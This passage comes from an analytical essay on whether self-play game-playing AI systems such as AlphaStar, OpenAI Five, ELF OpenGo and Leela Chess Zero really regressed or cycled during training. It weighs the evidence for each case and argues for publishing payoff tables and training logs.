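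The tenth version clearly beat the ninth, but it differed in five ways, and the notes include the question "which was responsible?" The developers later credited mainly the 10% share and a longer period at the middle learning rate. They had some independent evidence for the 10% share. One of them had deliberately reversed the results of some training games and found that errors in 5% of the examples were enough to change the value output dramatically. Introducing a known fault shows how much damage it can do, but doesn't establish its effect on an earlier run.

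The fourteenth version beat the twelfth, but the developers could not tell whether it was stronger in general. It was their first version that could read ladders consistently, so it might have gained its rating points by repeatedly exploiting one weakness. Results against outside programs convinced them that it was stronger overall, and they planned to include such programs in their regular tests.

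### Bugs that could start a cycle

If these tests find a bug, they do not rule out a cycle, because the bug may have caused one. A bug can change which positions and opponents a network is trained on, and the network may then forget an old defence or start to cycle.

Errors in self-play can reinforce themselves. Minigo's second run almost always opened with the same corner move, and its developers wondered whether faulty normalisation early in training had established a preference that the network could no longer unlearn. They also describe a loop in which a program resigns too early, learns from those games that such positions are lost, and then resigns even earlier. In both cases, correcting the original fault might not undo its effects.

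A payoff table shows whether the versions form a cycle, whatever started it. To find the cause, developers could take a checkpoint from before the trouble and train four copies, with and without the bug and with and without past opponents. If only the copy with the bug and no past opponents enters a cycle, the bug and the lack of past opponents must have caused it together. If the bug produces a cycle even with past opponents, training against them is not enough to prevent one. Each copy would need several runs because chance also affects training.

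None of the large projects has published such an experiment. When developers found a bug but did not publish a payoff table, the bug may fully explain the loss of strength, but a cycle could also have occurred.

### The cases compared

The table applies these tests to the main cases. "Confidence" refers to the verdict, which is often narrower than the original claim.

| Case | Claimed or suspected cause | Evidence available | Missing test | Verdict | Confidence |
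|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar's early rushes | Later agents learned to stop them | The newest agents dominated the league | Late agents against the old rushes | Faded behaviour | High |
| AlphaStar's small run with plain self-play | Forgetting and cycling | Worst result against past versions averaged 46% | Full payoff table | Probably forgetting; a cycle is possible | Moderate |
| Tencent's copy of AlphaStar | Weak exploiters | Most unit types disappeared | Opponents who use those units well | Faded behaviour | High |
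| Three Xiangqi checkpoints | Strategy cycle | Wins of 62%, 54% and 63% in a circle | More games for the 54% result | Possible cycle | Low |
| Capture the Flag: following teammates | Better teamwork | Counts in games against one scripted bot | Late pairs against pairs that still follow | Faded behaviour, cause unknown | High |
| OpenAI Five: strategy collapse | Too few past opponents | No reported collapse | The same training without past opponents | A feared failure, not an observed one | High |
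| OpenAI's Rerun: Divine Rapier | Unstable value estimates | Rating fell with the item and rose without it | Value errors in both runs | Regression caused by the item | High |
| OpenAI Five: wards | Forgetting | One team member's memory | Old and new agents with the same wards | Undecided | – |
| ELF OpenGo: ladders | None given for the setbacks | The same positions throughout training | Learning-rate cut and restart tested separately | Forgetting, cause unknown | High |
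| ELF OpenGo: steps 300,000–400,000 | None given | Nash-averaged ratings fell | Individual results and numbers of games | Regression of uncertain size | Moderate |
| Leela Chess Zero, April 2018 | Training settings | Two testers measured a decline | One setting changed at a time | Regression, cause unknown | Moderate |
| Leela Chess Zero, May 2018 | Overfitting | Heavy reuse of positions; recovery after a change to the value error | Less reuse with nothing else changed | Mainly overfitting | Moderate |
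| Leela Chess Zero's test10 | Overfitting | Growing gap between training and test error | Less reuse of positions | Overfitting; loss of strength unproven | Moderate |
| Test40: erratic networks | Bug in the playing program | The developers found and corrected the fault | Published matches before and after the fix | Bug | High |
| Test40: pawn promotion | Batch normalisation | Quick recovery with a different method | Earlier networks on the same positions | Training fault; forgetting unproven | Moderate |
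| Leela Zero: no progress in four months | Overfitting | The newer network won 19 of 30 games; a tester had used wrong settings | A long match from varied openings | False alarm | Moderate |
| Leela Zero: networks 157 to 159 | Move to a larger network | ELF's win rate rose from 72.5% to 79.5% | Long direct match with equal simulations | Probable regression | Moderate |
| KataGo's ring weakness | Repairs that were too narrow | New exploiters beat old networks; old exploiters lost to new ones | Long training without ring positions | Shared weakness, not a cycle | High |
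| Minigo's fifth version | Overfitting | Worse than chance on games kept out of training | One change at a time from an earlier checkpoint | Overfitting, cause unknown | High |

*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) reports a small-scale version of the test missing for OpenAI Five. It compares training against the current version of an agent with training against earlier checkpoints in the card game Big 2. The agent trained against its current self did slightly better against all three fixed opponents, winning 43.5% of games against the strongest one, compared with 40.6% for the agent trained against checkpoints. The paper suggests that past opponents might make an agent more robust in longer training. These results can't show whether either agent cycled, because the agents were tested against fixed opponents and not against their own earlier versions.

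ELF OpenGo's intermediate models are public, so anyone with enough computing power could still fill in the payoff table. A tournament among 30 checkpoints with 400 games per pair would take 174,000 games, less than 1% of the number played during training. It would measure the Elo difference between evenly matched checkpoints to within about 17 points. Researchers could then compare the number of cycles with the number that appear by chance in simulated tournaments where the checkpoints have a fixed order of strength.

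## What developers report and what they leave out

Most of the missing tests in the table of cases need old checkpoints or match results that the developers have not published. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero don't appear in that table at all, while Leela Chess Zero, which copied their method, has five entries. DeepMind's training may have been much steadier, or DeepMind may have published less of what went wrong. A sceptic could argue for the second explanation like this:

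1. Laboratories publish the runs that succeeded.
2. They usually show progress as a rating curve, which can hide cycles and lost skills.
3. They rarely release failed runs, full payoff tables or checkpoints.
4. The absence of reported regressions is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

How weak depends on r, the probability that a regression would have appeared in print if there had been one. Silence multiplies the odds that there was none by

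1 / (1 − r)

If the published measure revealed half of all regressions and the developers mentioned half of those, the chance r that a regression gets reported would be 0.25. A reader who was 50% confident that training was steady would then be only 57% confident after seeing a report that mentions no regression. With an r of 0.9, the reader would be 91% confident.

### What the main articles disclose

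| System | Repeated runs | Failed or abandoned training | Material released | Results against past versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Two full runs with networks of different sizes | None mentioned | Sample games from training | Rating curve |
| AlphaZero | "Similar performance in all independent runs" | None mentioned | Pseudocode, selected match games | Rating curve |
| AlphaStar | One full league | None mentioned | Online games, pseudocode, settings | Part of the payoff table as a picture, counts of cycles |
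| OpenAI Five | One main run, one later run from scratch | Restarts, returns to earlier checkpoints, failed surgeries | Games against the world champions | Rating curve, win rate of the later run |
| Capture the Flag | One population of 30 agents | None mentioned | Video of games | Rating curve |
| ELF OpenGo | One main run, after an earlier prototype | Several mistakes by the developers | Code, models, 20 million games | Two kinds of rating, win rates against three fixed opponents |

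DeepMind's papers on AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero leave even some basic settings unclear. Tian and colleagues list the search constant c among the details they found missing or ambiguous, and they could not tell how many games AlphaZero's replay buffer held.

### Successful runs and the others

AlphaGo Zero had at least three training runs. Silver and colleagues show rating curves for the three-day and 40-day runs, but not for a preliminary run whose network they used to tune the search. Nothing suggests that the preliminary run went badly. They write that the training algorithm ran "without human intervention", which describes the run itself and not the earlier choice of settings.

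Silver and colleagues state that AlphaZero reached similar performance in all independent runs, citing a figure in the supplement. Its strength is therefore unlikely to be the result of a single lucky run. The result is weaker evidence about regressions, because two runs can lose strength at different times and still end at the same level.

The AlphaStar article includes a form on which the journal *Nature* asks about replication. Vinyals and colleagues answer that they saw no significant deviation in nine runs. These runs were evaluations against human players, for three races at three stages of training, rather than nine separately trained leagues. Vinyals and colleagues also state on the form that no data was excluded, but this does not show whether DeepMind had abandoned earlier training attempts.

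OpenAI is more open about its problems. Berner and colleagues describe more than twenty successful surgeries "along with many unsuccessful surgery attempts". They also admit that they settled many details, some of them important, for historical reasons or after preliminary tests. In one of their small experiments, the agent sometimes never learned to play competently when training used each piece of game data about eight times.

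In the conference slides *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, Tian notes that the system still trained a third of the time when the positions in each training batch were strongly correlated, so about two thirds of such attempts must have failed. The ELF OpenGo paper is unusually frank and describes other mistakes, but it does not mention these failures.

Developers can also choose the more flattering of two results. In the main text of the Capture the Flag study, Jaderberg and colleagues report that professional testers had a 25% win rate on changing maps, but leave out that the testers won consistently on a fixed map.

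The developers' articles concentrate on successful runs and contain little about the rest, but there is no sign that any laboratory hid a major collapse.

### How a smooth curve can mislead

ELF OpenGo is a direct test of the second premise because Tian and colleagues measured the same run in several ways. Self-play Elo rose fairly consistently, while the other measures showed swings and a decline. If they had published only the Elo curve, ELF OpenGo would have looked about as steady as AlphaGo Zero.

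AlphaGo Zero's rating curve is somewhat better evidence against cycles than plain self-play Elo. DeepMind's researchers fitted its ratings to games between successive players and added games against older programs with fixed ratings. A long cycle would probably have flattened the curve, but a small one could have gone unnoticed, as could the loss of a skill that games against the older programs didn't test. The run saved about 700 checkpoints, and the article doesn't report how many passed the promotion test or how badly the others lost.

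Vinyals and colleagues counted the cycles in AlphaStar's payoff table. OpenAI rated its OpenAI Five agents against a fixed set of opponents and warns that the resulting curve is biased against earlier agents.

Developers can also word a claim more strongly than their data support. In the caption of a chart of AlphaStar's league, Vinyals and colleagues write that later strategies prevailed "without much forgetting or cycling". In the main text, they drop the qualifier "much" and write that the same chart suggests the algorithm "does not cycle or regress". Taken literally, the caption also describes a growing share of test agents beating the main agents, which would be a serious regression. This is a wording error, as the chart's axis label makes clear that the main agents were beating more of the test agents.

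DeepMind has published behaviours that its programs later abandoned. The AlphaGo Zero article charts how often the program played particular corner sequences during training. After ten hours it preferred a weak corner move. After 47 hours it preferred an early corner invasion that human professionals also play, and later it preferred a new variation. The AlphaZero article has similar charts for chess and shogi openings. Developers can easily present such changes as progress, since the program appears to replace worse moves with better ones.

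Papers are also likely to report more on forgetting and other failures in the methods they argue against than in those they propose. Vinyals and colleagues published the poor results of plain self-play against its own past versions, which support their case for the league. Jaderberg and colleagues likewise show a self-play agent whose rating, unlike that of their own method, levelled off below that of strong human players.

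### ELF OpenGo's prototype

The prototype shows how a run can become impossible to check even when its developers are open about it. Tian and colleagues trained it in early 2018 with an experimental mixture of the AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero procedures. They decline to give further details because they changed the code during training. Tian's project timeline includes the step "Reproduce our own progress!"

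The prototype's network is public, so anyone can still play against it, but nobody can repeat its training to see whether it lost strength along the way or which change to the code made it stronger. Its rating history would be hard to interpret even if the developers published it, because each rise or fall could have come from a change in the code.

The final model is reproducible, but the evidence that it is superhuman depends on a prototype that nobody can reproduce. The prototype won all 20 games against top professionals, and Tian and colleagues infer that the final model is also superhuman because it beats the prototype. That inference would fail if there were a cycle in which the professionals could beat the final model, but this is very unlikely given how easily the prototype beat them.

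### How large the effect of selection could be

Training the same system twice can give very different results. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a program's chance events. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves differed so much that they could have passed for those of two different algorithms. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues trained several Atari-playing algorithms 100 times per game and found that conclusions drawn from only a few runs, as was then usual, were often unreliable.

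DeepMind's MuZero is a successor to AlphaZero that does not need to be given the rules of a game. The supplement to *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* (2020) gives MuZero's average score and standard deviation over ten training runs on each of five Atari games. Readers can use these figures to estimate how much a laboratory would exaggerate a typical result by training three times and publishing only the best run. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean.

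| Game | Average score | Standard deviation | Exaggeration from publishing the best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 210,060 | 15,521 | 6% |
| Breakout | 747 | 230 | 26% |
| Seaquest | 806,234 | 330,129 | 35% |
| Gravitar | 10,339 | 4,790 | 39% |
| Q*bert | 237,394 | 193,266 | 69% |

The figure for Q*bert is rough because the standard deviation is too large for the scores to be close to normally distributed. Atari games have no opponent, so the table shows how much training runs can vary but not how often self-play regresses. AlphaZero's training runs were similar to one another, which suggests that the variation may be much smaller in board games.

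Selective publication can make training look smoother than it usually is. If half of all runs contain a visible regression, a laboratory that trains three times and publishes the smoothest run will have a curve without one in seven cases out of eight. This requires no dishonesty, since a team that adjusts its settings after each disappointing run and writes up the first good one makes nearly the same selection.

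### Replies to the sceptic

A journal article has little room for failed experiments. AlphaZero's article in *Science* covers three games in five pages. But lack of space is a poor reason to leave out a payoff table, because the results of a tournament among 30 checkpoints fit in a small file.

Developers sometimes report failures in supplements, such as the spread of MuZero's scores. OpenAI also describes the Divine Rapier, which caused a clear regression, outside the main text of its paper. Someone who reads only the main articles will therefore underestimate how much developers disclose. The articles on AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero rarely report failed runs, but OpenAI discloses them more often.

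ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and Minigo all became very strong with methods close to DeepMind's, so AlphaGo Zero's success was not a fluke. These independent reproductions are weaker evidence that its training improved steadily. ELF OpenGo reproduced the strength without the steady improvement, and Tian describes its training as having "a lot of zig-zag".

Problems in a reproduction do not show that the original system had them, because the reproduction's developers had to guess any unpublished settings. Leela Chess Zero's test20 used a search constant of 5 and learned slowly. In ELF OpenGo's short comparison runs, a value of 5 did worse than 1.5. If DeepMind used a lower value, as seems likely, test20's slow progress is weak evidence about AlphaZero.

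Developers have released a great deal of data, but most of it shows how well the finished programs play. Vinyals and colleagues released all of AlphaStar's online games against people, but their data statement does not list the roughly 130 million games its agents played against each other. The data statement for AlphaGo Zero lists only two collections of human games. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, DeepMind published ten of the 100 games in AlphaZero's first match against the chess engine Stockfish, and about 200 of the 1,000 in the later one. Even a complete set of these games would not show whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could beat a later one. Researchers could test this for ELF OpenGo by playing its intermediate models against each other.

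After these replies, the argument still works for small cycles and for the loss of particular skills, which a rating curve would probably miss. It is much weaker for a large, lasting collapse, because almost any of the published measures would have shown one, and it would have been hard to reconcile with the strength of the final programs.

### The opposite bias in volunteer projects

Volunteer projects publish nearly every network and match, so their records contain many apparent regressions caused by chance. Suppose a project releases 40 networks a day, as Leela Chess Zero did in test20, and plays 400 games without draws between each network and its predecessor. Even if strength never changes, about one network a day will appear at least 35 Elo points weaker.

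Users' reports are also selective. Someone whose favourite network loses a match may open a thread with an alarming title, while someone who finds no change has little reason to post. Corrections often appear much later in the same thread, as happened with the claim that Leela Zero had made no progress in four months. Many testers also use their own hardware, time limits and openings, so there are more ways for chance or faulty settings to cause an apparent decline.

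Counting reported regressions is a bad way to compare the stability of these systems. Leela Chess Zero's five entries describe real faults, but they were reported partly because hundreds of people were watching. A laboratory that got a bad result from a checkpoint and a better one the next day would probably have published neither.

Outsiders can correct biased reporting more easily for Leela Zero than for AlphaGo Zero. When users doubted a Leela Zero result, they downloaded both networks and played the match again, sometimes on the same day. Nobody outside DeepMind can replay a match between two AlphaGo Zero checkpoints.

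Even careful developers make small mistakes in their accounts. Berner and colleagues date the training of Rerun from 18 May to 12 June 2019, less than four weeks, but then state that it took two months. The ELF OpenGo paper gives twelve hours as the length of a comparison between two training schemes, while Tian's slides give a day. Neither discrepancy changes a conclusion, but readers noticed them only because the developers had described the same thing twice. Most details of a large training run are reported once or not at all.

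### What would make a claim of steady progress checkable

A developer who claims that training progressed steadily would have to publish at least the following:

1. **The number of runs.** This includes abandoned ones, with the reason for stopping each and its rating curve up to that point. If there was only one run, the developer should state that.
2. **A payoff table.** It should cover checkpoints at regular intervals, chosen before anyone sees the results, and give the wins, draws and losses of every pair.
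3. **The match conditions.** Thinking time, starting positions and software version can each change or reverse a result.
4. **Results against fixed outside opponents.** These can reveal a weakness that all the checkpoints share.
5. **A dated log of changes.** It should include restarts, returns to earlier checkpoints and every change to the code or settings.

Tian recommends logging the random seeds, the scripts and their arguments, and the exact code version, which ELF's developers embedded in the compiled program. Tian also advises keeping the raw output and the scripts that turn it into figures. Fixed seeds alone would not make a large run repeatable, because thousands of machines deliver their games in a different order each time.

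Readers could then check whether each checkpoint beat all the earlier ones, and whether there were more exceptions than chance would produce. To detect the loss of a particular skill, they would also need a fixed set of test positions, like the ladders Tian and colleagues used.

Most projects could play enough games to fill the table. A tournament of the size suggested above for ELF OpenGo would have added 3.6% to the number of games in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. Dota 2 games take much longer, but ten checkpoints with 100 games per pair would need only 4,500 games, and OpenAI already played that many to rate six new checkpoints. For a fair comparison, the ten checkpoints would have had to come from a period between major updates to the game.

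A company that does not want to release its networks could still publish the table of match results. Readers could look for cycles in it, though they would have to trust that the company ran the matches properly. If the company also gave an outside group private access to a few checkpoints, that group could repeat some of the matches.
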